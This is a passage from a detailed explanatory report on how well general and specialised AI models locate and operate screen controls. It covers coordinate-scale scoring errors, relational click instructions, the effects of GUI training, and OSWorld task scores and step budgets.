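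When Sacco and colleagues converted Gemini's answers and rescored them, Gemini reached 78.1%, marginally above GPT-5.6 Sol. The same conversion raised Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max from 2.8% to 55.4%, about level with GTA1-32B. The official ranking still uses the unconverted scores.

The error is arguably Gemini's, because it returned normalised coordinates even though the prompt specified pixels and ruled out normalised values. Sacco and colleagues want answers that a computer could carry out directly, and a harness that treated Gemini's numbers as pixels would click in the wrong place almost every time.

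The fair score for Gemini when comparing general and specialised models is 78.1%, with its answers converted from a 0-to-1000 grid. Google documents this grid, and harnesses built for Gemini routinely convert the numbers. PointerBench's scoring software does the same for specialised models such as UI-Venus-2-9B, which also answers on this kind of grid. The 3.1% score, measured without conversion, shows what can happen when someone swaps one model for another without changing the harness.

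Other papers convert the models' coordinates before scoring them. The software for *MedSPOT* (2026), a click test on medical programs, puts every model's answers on one scale. *LookAnything* (2026), which studies where people in images are looking, also swaps the two coordinates for Gemini models, because they give the vertical position first.

Conversion works only if a model sticks to one scale. Shi and colleagues asked Gemini 4 for the pixel positions of symbols in architectural drawings and floor plans. Of its 94 answers, 14 contained numbers above 1000, which could only be pixels, while most of the others were on the grid. On one set of drawings, Gemini scored 53% with the best rule they tried for telling the two scales apart. When they changed two sentences of the prompt to request the grid, it found 85% of the symbols. The model is more clearly at fault here, since no fixed conversion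 can repair its answers, but a developer who knows that it mixes scales can still avoid the problem by changing the prompt.

The best scale also varies between models. The experiments in *What Looks Like a Capability Limit in Vision-Language Models Is a Readout Limit* (2026) changed only how the prompt described positions. On one task, the normalised scale scored 15.8 points higher than pixels, but a model with different training did not show that advantage. The makers of the specialised model MAI-UI complain in *Why your AI Agent keeps misclicking* that reports of high click scores rarely mention the coordinate system, the prompt or whether the model could zoom in.

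Some very low scores reflect real failures rather than scale errors. *Think Before You Locate* (2026) tests for a scale error in the small general model Qwen3.5-4B, which did badly at locating things in medical images. The same answers got 4.52 and 4.55 out of 100 when scored on both scales, so the model had failed at the task. PointerBench gives xAI's Grok 4.5 an average of 10.2% and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 5.7%. Without the same check, these scores are weak evidence that either model clicks badly.

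### "The button to the right of Save"

People often describe a control by what is next to it. *GUI-PRIMITIVES* (Jahin and Parvez, 2026) tested whether models can follow such instructions. In results from August 2026, the best of 19 models, Claude Opus 4.7, clicked the right element on about 32% of the items that people had checked, while people scored 97%.

The test has 994 items in pairs. The items in a pair share a screenshot and a landmark but have different relations, such as "left of" and "right of", and different correct targets. A model that always clicks the most prominent button gets at most one of the two right. The seven relations include above and below, inside and outside, nearest and farthest, and first and second in a list.

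The 97% and the 32% come from different tasks. Five people saw two marked boxes and chose the one that matched the instruction, while the models had to find the target on the whole screen. On the 185 checked items, Claude Opus 4.7 clicked inside one of the two boxes 62 times, and 60 of those clicks (also 97%) were in the correct box. Jahin and Parvez conclude that the strongest models can tell left from right about as well as people, but mostly miss both boxes.

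That conclusion may be too generous. The 62 items are probably the easier ones, so success on them doesn't prove that the model interpreted the other 123 correctly. About 28% of Opus's failed clicks landed on or near the landmark, so it may have located "Save", for example, without using the rest of the instruction. Some of these clicks could instead be near misses, since the target is often close to the landmark. Across all 19 models, clicks that landed in either box were no more accurate than chance for two of the relations, inside versus outside and visible versus hidden.

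In a further experiment, Jahin and Parvez drew numbered marks on the two candidates and asked for a number instead of a position. GPT-5's score rose from 30% to 87%, so it had understood most of the instructions but couldn't find the targets. OS-Atlas, the only specialised model in the study, rose from 10% to 52%, about what guessing would give. It may not have understood the relations, or its training on clicks may have left it poor at answering with a number. Claude Opus 4.7 reached only 40%, worse than guessing, which suggests that something about the marks or the answer format interfered.

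These scores are well below GPT-5.6 Sol's 82% on professional applications, partly because Jahin and Parvez tested older models. They used the commercial models available to them in May 2026, including Opus 4.7 and GPT-5, which scored 61.8% and 23.0% on PointerBench. Newer models click much more accurately. In *From Seeing to Reporting*, Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026) tested GPT-6.1 on 600 ScreenSpot-Pro items, and it hit 86% of the targets with a second pass on an enlarged crop.

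The wording of the instructions also matters. ScreenSpot-Pro and most of PointerBench name or describe the target, so a model can search for it directly. In GUI-Primitives, the model must first find a landmark and then locate the target relative to it. The leading models in PointerBench did this almost perfectly in spreadsheets, but spreadsheets have regular, labelled rows and columns, which ordinary program windows lack.

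The 290 real screenshots among the 994 items were the hardest. The published counts imply that the 19 models together hit about 2% of these targets, and that Opus 4.7 and GPT-5 hit about 11%. The screenshots come from UI-Vision, where OS-Atlas scores 9.0% with ordinary instructions, but it hit none of the 290 targets when the instructions used relations. This suggests that relational wording makes an already hard test harder, though an unnoticed flaw in the set-up could also explain the result.

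Jahin and Parvez did catch one such flaw. OpenAI and Anthropic shrink large screenshots before their models process them, so the models give positions that refer to the smaller image. When Jahin and Parvez ran ScreenSpot-Pro for comparison, they had to rescale 1,297 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 1,581 answers.

### Pixels or page structure

An agent in a web browser can find its targets by sight or by using other information about the page, and ComponentBench measures how much that other information helps. Guan and colleagues built 2,910 short tasks around common parts of web pages, such as date pickers, sliders and sortable tables. Each task takes more than a single click but is much shorter than a typical office job, and people needed a median of two steps. Software checks whether the page reaches the required state within 20 steps.

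The agents worked in up to four ways. With pixel control, they saw only the screenshot and answered with coordinates. With numbered marks, they saw a numbered label on each control and chose a number. With the accessibility tree, they chose an element from a text outline of the page, which browsers also provide for screen readers. With Browser-Use, a separate harness, they received information from the page's code and could take up to four actions per step, so these scores are not directly comparable with the others.

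Six of the seven models were general. The only specialised one, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, used pixel control in its own harness.

| Model | Kind | Browser-Use | Accessibility tree | Numbered marks | Pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | General | 95.2% | 89.6% | 87.1% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | General | 90.4% | 81.5% | 77.0% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | General | 85.8% | 79.1% | 74.7% | 77.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | General | 87.4% | 77.7% | 73.5% | 63.3% |
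| Qwen3-VL-235B | General | 78.8% | 77.0% | 54.4% | 50.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | General | 87.0% | 83.1% | 78.5% | 48.9% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Specialised | – | – | – | 12.6% |

GPT-5 mini dropped from 83.1% with the accessibility tree to 48.9% with pixels. It could evidently choose the right actions on many tasks but couldn't find or hit the controls by sight. GPT-5.4, which clicks more accurately, scored slightly higher with pixels than with the tree. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest pixel score, with the harness converting its 0-to-1000 coordinates. The related Gemini 3.5 Flash scored only 1.5% on PointerBench without that conversion.

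Pixel control scores were 14.3 points lower on average on moderately cluttered pages, while scores with the accessibility tree barely changed. GPT-5.4 scored higher with pixels than with the accessibility tree on clean pages (86.1% against 81.6%), but lower on cluttered ones (72.6% against 82.3%).

Access to the page's code does not help on every task. On tasks that involve dragging, such as moving a card between columns, the six general models averaged 57.4% with pixels but only 29.7% with Browser-Use, which has no good substitute for a real drag. Resizing a table column was the hardest task type. People did it in about two steps, but the general models succeeded only 24.4% of the time across the four modes. The task requires grabbing the column's border, the same kind of thin target that causes trouble in PointerBench.

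Most failures had a main cause other than clicking the wrong element. Guan and colleagues used software to classify 8,864 failed runs from five of the general models. In 20.2% of them, the agent found the right slider or similar control but could not set it to the right value. In another 19.9%, it lost an open menu or a selection before it could finish. It aimed at the wrong element in only 11.2%. That share was 31.6% when GPT-5.4 labelled the failures of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so the exact figure is uncertain, but it was under a third in both analyses.

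UI-TARS-1.5-7B averaged 40.6% on PointerBench, close to GPT-5.4's 46.2%. On ComponentBench, however, it completed 12.6% of the tasks, compared with 83.8% for GPT-5.4, and ran out of steps on 87%. It could find many targets but rarely completed a task that takes a person two steps. UI-TARS is only one model, and its 7 billion parameters are far fewer than Qwen3-VL-235B's 235 billion, so the ComponentBench results don't show whether it did badly because of its specialised training or its size.

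## The same base model before and after GUI training

The ComponentBench results couldn't separate the effect of UI-TARS-1.5-7B's training from the effect of its small size. Most comparisons between general and specialised models have the same problem, and the models usually differ in age and developer too. The problem is worse with GPT, Claude and Gemini, because their developers don't publish the models' sizes.

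A specialised GUI model starts as an exact copy of its base model and keeps the same design and number of parameters. Any difference in what the two can do must therefore come from the later training or from how the testers prompted them. Comparing them can't show which part of the training was responsible, because developers usually change the data, the method and the answer format together.

### Three models from one line

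*GUI-Perturbed* (Wang, Sikka and colleagues, April 2026) is the fullest comparison of this kind. It covers three models with 7 billion parameters each. Qwen2.5-VL-7B is a general model from Alibaba. UI-TARS-1.5-7B is that model after ByteDance trained it further on screen material. GTA1-7B is UI-TARS-1.5-7B after a round of reinforcement learning that rewarded clicks inside the target.

The test uses saved copies of real web pages, which a script can alter before it takes a screenshot. It has 390 items, each in four versions:

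- the original page
- a restyled page, with a new visual style and the buttons in a different order
- the page at 70% browser zoom
- the page with smaller text

Every target has a direct instruction that names it ("Click on 'Submit' button") and a relational one that describes where it is ("Click on the button above 'Email'"). The models answered each instruction with and without writing out their reasoning first. The researchers checked the items by hand and kept only those that were sound in all four versions.

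The table averages the results with and without reasoning. The ScreenSpot figures are published scores that Wang and colleagues quote for comparison.

| Test | Qwen2.5-VL-7B (general) | UI-TARS-1.5-7B (specialised) | GTA1-7B (specialised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot-Pro | 27.6% | 42.0% | 50.1% |
| ScreenSpot-v2 | 88.8% | 89.7% | 92.4% |
| Direct instructions, original page | 86.9% | 91.0% | 92.8% |
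| Direct instructions, 70% zoom | 83.6% | 84.9% | 89.2% |
| Relational instructions, original page | 45.0% | 35.0% | 65.8% |
| Relational instructions, 70% zoom | 40.1% | 29.6% | 57.8% |

ByteDance's training raised the ScreenSpot-Pro score by 14 points but lowered accuracy on relational instructions by 10 points. With 390 items, a 10-point loss is unlikely to be due to chance. GTA1 did much better on relational instructions than either of the models it was derived from, though it still missed a third of the targets.

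The base model scored 42 points lower on relational instructions than on direct ones, so the weakness predates the specialised training. Jahin and Parvez found that much larger general models also struggled with relational instructions. One model, told to click the link to the left of "Side effects", correctly named the link in its reasoning but then clicked a link on the right.

Written reasoning helped Qwen2.5-VL and UI-TARS with relational instructions. For UI-TARS, it narrowed the gap between direct and relational accuracy from 63.3 points to 48.7. GTA1 did worse with reasoning in every condition. Its developers had trained it to output only a position, and it has no reasoning format of its own, so Wang and colleagues adapted one from UI-TARS. The unfamiliar format may have caused the lower accuracy, or reinforcement learning may have left the model less able to use reasoning in any format.

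### Zoomed and restyled pages

At 70% zoom, the models lost between 3.3 and 6.2 points on direct instructions and between 4.9 and 7.9 on relational ones. The loss was statistically significant in 9 of 12 comparisons. Neither specialised model was clearly more robust than the base model.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised where things usually are at one scale, because they observed clicks where the target would have been on the full-size page. But zooming out also makes the target smaller. At 70% zoom, a button has 49% of its original area (0.7 × 0.7), so a slightly inaccurate click is more likely to miss. Enlarging the zoomed-out screenshot until the button is back to its original size would help separate the two explanations.

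Average accuracy hides many changes in individual answers. Wang and colleagues also measured the flip rate, which is the share of items whose result changed in either direction when the page changed. Across all models and conditions, zooming flipped 726 of 4,680 results (15.5%), with 485 hits becoming misses and 241 misses becoming hits. Restyling flipped almost as many, 698 (14.9%), but accuracy barely changed because the 378 new misses were nearly offset by 320 new hits. Even when average accuracy is stable, a redesign can break the one click that someone's daily task depends on.

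On restyled pages, the models' flip rates were 9% to 11% for direct instructions and 19% to 22% for relational ones. The test may account for part of that difference. The script alters the page before picking the nearest clickable element as the landmark, so moving the buttons can also change the instruction.

### A failed repair

Wang and colleagues then tried to fix UI-TARS-1.5-7B by training it on altered pages. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original model and trains a small set of added parameters, here 0.042% of the total.

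The training did not improve UI-TARS's average score on the original pages, which was 63.3% beforehand across both kinds of instruction. After training on 6,500 altered examples, it scored 63.1%, regardless of the mixture of alterations. With about 25,000, it scored 62.9% after one pass through the data and 61.4% after three. Training on 25,000 examples from existing datasets of screens also gave 62.9%. None of the trained versions handled zoom noticeably better.

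The smallest of these losses are not meaningful, because Wang and colleagues report two scores for the untrained UI-TARS, 63.0% and 63.3%, that differ by as much. The loss after three passes is more likely to be real, since that version also dropped about 6 points on the desktop part of ScreenSpot-v2. Wang and colleagues attribute this loss to the larger amount of data, but the single pass through 25,000 examples did almost no harm, so repetition may be the better explanation.

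They note that they tested only one light training method and that others might succeed. Their result suggests that simply adding more screenshots may not make an agent robust, but it gives little evidence about what full retraining or reinforcement learning could do.

### Does supervised training harm spatial reasoning?

Based on the scores of 45.0%, 35.0% and 65.8%, Wang and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning on GUI data can damage a model's understanding of spatial relations, and that reinforcement learning with a reward for accurate clicks teaches it better. The scores fit that explanation, but they come from only three models, which differ in more than their training method.

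ByteDance has not published how it trained UI-TARS-1.5, so Wang and colleagues describe the training of the earlier UI-TARS, which learned from about 50 billion tokens of GUI material and then learned to prefer better answers to worse ones. *GUI-Libra* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists UI-TARS among the models trained with both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If that is also true of version 1.5, the model that supposedly shows the harm of supervised training had also received reinforcement learning, which is supposed to remedy that harm.

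GTA1 was also trained on different examples. In the test, its prompt required only the position of an element, while the UI-TARS prompt offered ten kinds of action, including scrolling, waiting and asking the user for help. The simpler task could explain some of GTA1's lead.

Yang and colleagues ran a better-controlled experiment on supervised training. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-VL-3B on the same 81,000 steps, changing only what each copy had to reproduce. The copy that learned to give just the click position improved modestly on ScreenSpot-v2. The copy that learned to give the whole action, without reasoning, got slightly worse. The third copy had to write a long passage of reasoning before the action, and its accuracy fell substantially.

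So supervised training can help or hurt clicking, depending on what the model has to copy. In ordinary supervised training every token counts equally towards the loss, the error that training tries to reduce. The reasoning in this collection averages 210 tokens per step, while a click position takes only a few. The model therefore gets most of its training signal from imitating prose. Yang and colleagues' remedy is to mix in examples without reasoning and to give the important tokens more weight:

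loss = −(log p(reasoning) + α × log p(action) + β × log p(position)) / (R + αA + βP)

Here p is the probability the model gives to the correct text, and R, A and P are the numbers of tokens in each part. The weights are α and β, and setting both to 1 gives ordinary supervised training. Suppose a step has 210 tokens of reasoning, 30 for the action and 10 for the position. With equal weights, the position makes up 10/250, or 4%, of the total. Raising β to 10 increases the position's share to 100/340, or 29%.

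This experiment doesn't settle the question about spatial relations, because the instructions in ScreenSpot-v2 mostly name or describe their targets directly. It doesn't obviously explain UI-TARS either, since Yang and colleagues class that model's reasoning as short. A cleaner test would train two copies of UI-TARS-1.5 on GTA1's data, one with supervised fine-tuning and one with reinforcement learning, and give both the same prompt. Until someone runs that test, it is reasonable to believe that GUI training can weaken one skill while improving another, but too early to say which factor is responsible.

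### Training on the programs in the test

The gains from GUI training can be far larger than these losses. In *GUI-360°*, Mu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) released a large collection of recorded work in Word, Excel and PowerPoint, with a test taken from the same recordings. In the click part of the test, the model sees a screenshot and a description of the next step and must find the right control.

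| Model | Kind | Before tuning on GUI-360° | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | General | 9.4% | – |
| GPT-4.1 | General | 11.4% | – |
| GPT-5 | General | 25.3% | – |
| o3 | General | 30.0% | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | General base | 35.8% | 82.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Specialised | 62.3% | 82.5% |

OpenAI shrinks large screenshots, so the GPT scores may be somewhat too low if the testers didn't correct for this. The rise in the Qwen score is harder to dispute, because both scores come from the same base model on the same test.

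Before tuning, UI-TARS was 26 points ahead of its base model. After both had trained on about 79,000 click examples from the three programs, they were level. ByteDance's earlier GUI training therefore added almost nothing once the base model had trained enough on the same software.

These results may not carry over to other software. Mu and colleagues put 80% of the recordings into the training set and 20% into the test set. No recording is in both, so the models could not have memorised the answers. But both sets cover the same three programs and share documents, because the whole collection started from 66 prepared files. The descriptions in both sets are notes that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 wrote while carrying out the tasks. A tuned model was therefore trained on the same ribbons and menus that appear in the test, often around the same documents, and has learned how the instructions are usually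 worded.

The result shows that a small model can become good at clicking in programs it was trained on, given tens of thousands of examples. Whether the training would also help in programs outside the collection remains unknown. Training on Word and Excel and testing on PowerPoint would have begun to test this, but Mu and colleagues used the same split throughout.

A second part of their test asks for the whole next action, given only the user's overall request. From screenshots alone, tuning raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 17.5% to 50.1%, while GPT-4.1 got 2.8% and GPT-5 got 8.6%. When the models also received a list of the controls on the screen, GPT-4.1 (39.2%) and GPT-5 (34.9%) outscored the tuned Qwen model (25.8%).

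This suggests that the GPT models could often choose the right action but couldn't locate where on the screen to perform it, as with GPT-4o in earlier tests. But the comparison is biased in their favour, because an answer counts as correct only if it matches the recording, and the recordings are of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 working with that same list of controls. GPT-4.1 may have gained points because some of the recorded actions were its own.

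### Training on invented screens

Collecting recordings from real programs is slow, and some programs are expensive to license or hard to install. *AutoGUIWorld* (Hunyuan AI Data Team, Tencent, 2026) uses an image generator to draw the screens instead. A planning model writes a task and a list of actions, and describes what each action should change. The generator then edits the current screenshot to show the result. Another model marks where the click should go, and a checking model removes steps that don't make sense.

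The team trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a general model, on 79,266 such steps. Its ScreenSpot-Pro score rose from 31.7% to 57.1%, with gains on both text (41.2% to 72.0%) and icons (16.2% to 32.9%).

The starting score is suspiciously low. Alibaba's MAI-UI team tested the same base model for the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) and got 64.5% without zooming, which is higher than the Hunyuan team's score for the model after training. The two teams used different harnesses. The Hunyuan team's harness requires a particular answer format, has the model answer without a separate reasoning stage, and counts unreadable answers as misses.

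Much of the 25-point gain could therefore come from learning to work with that harness. If harness problems had spoiled the same share of the untrained model's answers on text and icons, fixing them would multiply both scores by the same factor. The actual factors, 1.7 for text and 2.0 for icons, are close enough to be consistent with this explanation, but better clicking could produce the same pattern.

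The trained model also completed more whole tasks in real programs. The success rate rose from 33.0% to 40.8% on OSWorld, and from 14.0% to 32.2% on ScienceBoard, a test with scientific software. Half of the extra ScienceBoard successes came from one program, the calculator KAlgebra. These scores come from the same harness, so the same doubt applies.

After training, however, success on OSWorld's Chrome tasks fell from 39.0% to 26.0%, although Chrome screens made up 44% of the training data. Success on a Windows test fell from 11.2% to zero. Invented screens can evidently teach a model something about real programs, but a large share of training examples for a program does not guarantee that the model will get better at it.

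Alibaba's own specialised model gives a more believable estimate of how much GUI training adds to a recent base model. The MAI-UI team trained Qwen-UI-Agent from the general model Qwen3.5-27B and tested both. The score on ScreenSpot-Pro rose from 68.4% to 76.6%, a much smaller gain than the Hunyuan team's. The base model already scored higher than older specialised models such as OpenCUA-72B (60.8%), which has over twice as many parameters.

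Qwen-UI-Agent scored 70.0% on UI-Vision, compared with 46.6% for its base model. Training aimed narrowly at ScreenSpot-Pro would probably have produced the opposite pattern. However, developers sometimes train on UI-Vision's material, as GTA1's did, so a high score may partly reflect familiarity with it.

### The cost to other abilities

A model trained only on GUI data may lose other abilities. This matters even if it is used only to operate computers, because computer tasks often require arithmetic, reading charts or following detailed instructions.

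The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report*, from July 2026, compares models on 13 tests that have little or nothing to do with clicking. The MAI-UI team ran every model itself. The table shows 11 of the tests.

| Test | Qwen3.5-27B (base) | Qwen-UI-Agent | GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | EvoCUA-32B | UI-Venus-1.5-30B | OpenCUA-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (university questions with images) | 73.5 | 72.4 | 39.5 | 58.4 | 32.4 | 31.0 |
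| RealWorldQA (everyday photographs) | 83.1 | 83.1 | 76.7 | 75.4 | 75.3 | 66.4 |
| CharXiv (scientific charts) | 76.8 | 77.7 | 50.9 | 58.1 | 44.7 | 39.6 |
| MathVision (maths with diagrams) | 82.0 | 82.8 | 50.6 | 60.8 | 36.8 | 26.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic questions) | 86.0 | 86.5 | 73.9 | 77.1 | 65.6 | 58.8 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 90.4 | 90.2 | 84.5 | 64.0 | 81.3 | 70.6 |
| Tau2-Bench (customer service with tools) | 89.2 | 89.9 | 6.1 | 48.9 | 22.7 | 14.4 |
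| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 41.1 | 50.1 | 0.0 | 5.6 | 3.2 | 9.0 |
| Claw-Eval (multi-step assistant tasks) | 66.9 | 73.5 | 29.6 | 46.3 | 30.6 | 26.4 |
| BFCL-v4 (calling software functions) | 71.3 | 74.2 | 32.7 | 48.8 | 19.8 | 28.3 |
| QwenClawBench (multi-step assistant tasks) | 48.5 | 44.2 | 5.1 | 18.6 | 6.4 | 11.4 |

Qwen-UI-Agent scored within 1.1 points of its base model on all seven tests of knowledge, vision and instruction-following. It improved on most of the tests that involve tools but lost 4.3 points on QwenClawBench.

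The MAI-UI team attributes this to having the model practise what it could already do. Before training, they asked the starting model questions about maths, coding, images and other subjects, and kept its correct answers. They then mixed a small proportion of these into the GUI training data. Harder questions that the model had got wrong were much less effective, apparently because learning new material competes with the GUI training.

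Qwen-UI-Agent probably improved on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, because its training covers typed commands as well as mouse clicks. A model trained only to click would lack this preparation. About 41% of Qwen-UI-Agent's actions on OSWorld are commands.

The other four specialised models score far lower, and the MAI-UI team presents them as models that specialised too narrowly. That may be true, but the table can't confirm it because it doesn't include their base models. All four came out before Qwen-UI-Agent, and some of their bases may have been much weaker than Qwen3.5-27B, so age and size again confound the comparison. OpenCUA-72B's score of 31.0 on MMMU-Pro could mean that training destroyed a lot of knowledge or that the model never had it.

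Some results hint that GUI training does real damage. EvoCUA-32B beats GUI-Owl-1.5-32B on most of the general tests but scores 20 points lower at following exact instructions, a gap that a difference in overall ability would not explain. GUI-Owl's zero on Terminal-Bench also looks more like an inability to work in an unfamiliar format than complete ignorance of commands.

Qwen-UI-Agent is a single example, tested by its own developer, but it is enough to show that a model can gain GUI skill without losing its other abilities. When models do lose abilities, the loss seems to depend on what developers leave out of the training data.

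## Whole tasks on a standard desktop test

*OSWorld*, a desktop test released in April 2024, provides the longest record for comparing how many whole tasks general and specialised models finish, which click tests can't show. Developers of both kinds of model report scores on it, and its maintainers run many of the models themselves.

### What the tasks involve

OSWorld's 369 tasks run on an Ubuntu Linux virtual machine (a simulated computer). A script checks only the end result of each task.

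Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed every task and found most of them simple by human standards. The median task needs six actions. One example is filling the background layer of an image with green without changing the object on top. About 12% of tasks need more than 20 actions, and 5% need more than 50. One of the longest, marking a set of multiple-choice exams and entering the results in a spreadsheet, needs 104 actions.

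College students completed 72.36% of the tasks, while the best model in 2024 completed 12.24%. Epoch AI suspects that the students had to learn some of the programs as they went, and that vague instructions and faulty tasks caused some of their failures. A model that scores above 72% has therefore beaten casual users, but not necessarily people who know the software well.

About 8% of the tasks require something the program can't do, and the agent passes these by reporting that the task is impossible. An agent that gave this answer on every task would score about 8%, which is higher than some real models have scored.

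Many of the tasks can also be done partly or entirely without the GUI. Epoch AI estimates that an agent can complete about 15% of them entirely in a terminal, a window for typed commands. In another 30%, it can replace much of the clicking with commands and short Python scripts. For example, it can fill a spreadsheet's blank cells by editing the file with a script.

The official results include a separate table for models that are given no code tool and no text outline of the screen. Single-model scores in this section come from that table unless otherwise noted. These models can still run code by opening a terminal on the screen and typing into it. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 install two Python packages for handling tabular data, although its harness offered no code tool.

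Some of a general model's lead on OSWorld could come from skill with commands. In Alibaba's tests, four specialised models scored between 0% and 9% on command-line work. However, Epoch AI did not measure how often agents use commands in OSWorld.

### The repaired version

XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong, which maintains OSWorld, spent over 400 hours checking the tasks before release. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and ByteDance still reported about 300 problems. About ten people spent two months on repairs, and the lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* presented the repaired benchmark on 28 July 2025.

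Some tasks had broken because the web changed. One relied on a download button that speedtest.net had since removed, and other sites had begun to block automated visitors. Some tasks started in the wrong state. In one, the agent had to insert a picture at the cursor, which the set-up script moved to the ninth line by pressing the down key eight times. If the word processor was still loading, the cursor might not reach that line.

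Other scripts rejected correct work. For example, when a task asked for double spacing in the first two paragraphs, an agent could reasonably change the empty line between them or leave it alone. A few tasks that the team had marked as impossible turned out to be possible, such as changing a code editor's background by installing an extension.

XLANG Lab says it mostly corrected the scripts and changed instructions only where necessary, to keep scores as continuous as possible. Epoch AI, however, reports that most of the instructions changed. Either way, an agent could score higher on the new version without having improved, so XLANG Lab asks researchers to compare new results only with each other. The 12.24% from 2024 is therefore not comparable with the scores below.

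OSWorld-Verified also changes over time. By the time of Epoch AI's review, XLANG Lab had changed another 10% or so of the instructions, and about 10% of the tasks relied on live websites. Testers may also leave out eight tasks that use Google Drive, leaving 361. It is reasonable to compare results from 2025 and 2026 when the difference is large, but a small rise may be due to changes in the test.

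### Two years of scores

The scores in the table come from Yutori's copy of the official results, and all are for a limit of 100 steps. The dates are those of the results, and some of the models were already several months old by then.

| Date | Model | Kind | Task success rate | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | General | 41.4% | 1 |
| July 2025 | OpenCUA-32B | Specialised | 34.8% | 3 |
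| July 2025 | computer-use-preview | Specialised | 30.5% | 2 |
| July 2025 | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Specialised | 27.4% | 2 |
| July 2025 | o3 | General | 23.0% | 1 |
| July 2025 | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | General | 5.0% | 1 |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | General | 62.9% | 1 |
| October 2025 | DeepMiner-Mano-72B | Specialised | 53.9% | 1 |
| October 2025 | UI-TARS-2 | Specialised | 53.1% | 1 |
| March 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General | 72.1% | 1 |
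| April 2026 | Holo3-35B-A3B | Specialised | 80.4% | 2 |
| April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | General | 73.1% | 1 |
| July 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1 | General | 80.7% | 1 |
| August 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | General | 83.4% | 1 |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | General | 86.0% | 1 |

General models were never uniformly worse than specialised models at whole tasks, even when the specialised models clicked far more accurately. In July 2025, the best and worst models in the table were both general. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored lower than an agent that called every task impossible. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a specialised model built on a base model from the same family, scored over five times as high as Qwen2.5-VL-72B with a tenth of the parameters. GUI training clearly helped models like these, but Claude Sonnet 4 scored higher than all the specialised models.

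OpenAI's o3, a general model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 23.0%, compared with about 5% for the older GPT-4o. XLANG Lab took this as a sign that better general training and reasoning improve computer use even when developers don't aim for it.

Claude's lead over the best specialised model grew to 9 points in October 2025. In April 2026, Holo3, from France's H Company, took first place among single models, 7 points ahead of the next best. It held first place until July, when Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 passed it by 0.3 points, or about one task.

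Specialised models as a group had not caught up with general models, though Holo3 was an exception. The next-best specialised model in this table of the official results, Alibaba's GUI-Owl-1.5-32B, scored 55.4% in March 2026 with a budget of 50 steps.

Holo3 led partly because several strong general models had no official result. In June 2026, R&D World (2026) collected scores that developers had measured themselves. Anthropic reported 83.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 85.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, and OpenAI reported 78.7% for GPT-5.5. Google's Gemini appears in the official results only as part of combined systems. CodingFleet, a software review site, reproduces a 76.2% score that appears to be for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

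Developers choose their own harness and settings, so the figures they report are less comparable than the official ones. OpenAI once raised an older model's score on a desktop test by over nine points just by keeping screenshots at full resolution. For Claude Fable 5, though, Anthropic's figure of 85.0%, an average over five runs according to Agentpedia, was close to the 86.0% from the single official run.

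By autumn 2026, developers were moving to other tests. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it reported a score on OSWorld 2.0, a separate and harder test of 108 long tasks, but not on OSWorld-Verified.

### What extra steps bring

The maintainers tested many of the 2025 models with limits of 15, 50 and 100 steps. Some improved a lot when allowed more steps, while others hardly improved.

| Model | Kind | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | Gain from 15 to 100, in points |
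|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | General | 42.9% | 58.1% | 62.9% | 20.0 |
| o3 | General | 9.1% | 17.2% | 23.0% | 13.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | General | 31.2% | 43.9% | 41.4% | 10.2 |
| OpenCUA-72B | Specialised | 39.0% | 44.9% | 45.0% | 6.0 |
| OpenCUA-32B | Specialised | 29.7% | 34.1% | 34.8% | 5.1 |
| computer-use-preview | Specialised | 26.0% | 31.3% | 30.5% | 4.5 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Specialised | 24.5% | 27.3% | 27.4% | 2.9 |
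| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | General | 4.4% | – | 5.0% | 0.6 |

The number of steps allowed can greatly change the gap between two models. OpenCUA-72B was 4 points behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 15 steps and 18 points behind with 100.

The scores don't show why the gains differ, so any explanation is an inference. A low step limit rules out long tasks, but only 12% of the tasks need more than 20 actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 20 points, so some of its extra successes probably came on tasks that a perfect agent could have finished in 15 steps. Claude may have used the additional steps to explore menus, check its work and undo mistakes.

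More steps don't help an agent that is stuck. UI-TARS-1.5-7B ran out of steps on 87% of the short web tasks in ComponentBench, and an agent that keeps clicking an unresponsive button at step 15 may well still be clicking it at step 100. An agent may also lose track of a long task as older screenshots drop out of its input. Or it may stop early after wrongly marking the task complete, and a larger step budget doesn't prevent that.

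Specialised training may not explain these differences. Qwen2.5-VL-72B is a general model and gained almost nothing. The models that gained most were large commercial ones, so their size, reasoning or practice on long tasks could each explain the gains.

### How much chance there is in a score

A score on 361 tasks is an estimate of how an agent would do on all tasks of that kind. If the tasks were a random sample, the standard error of a score of 80% would be:

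√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.8 × 0.2/361) ≈ 0.021, or 2.1 points

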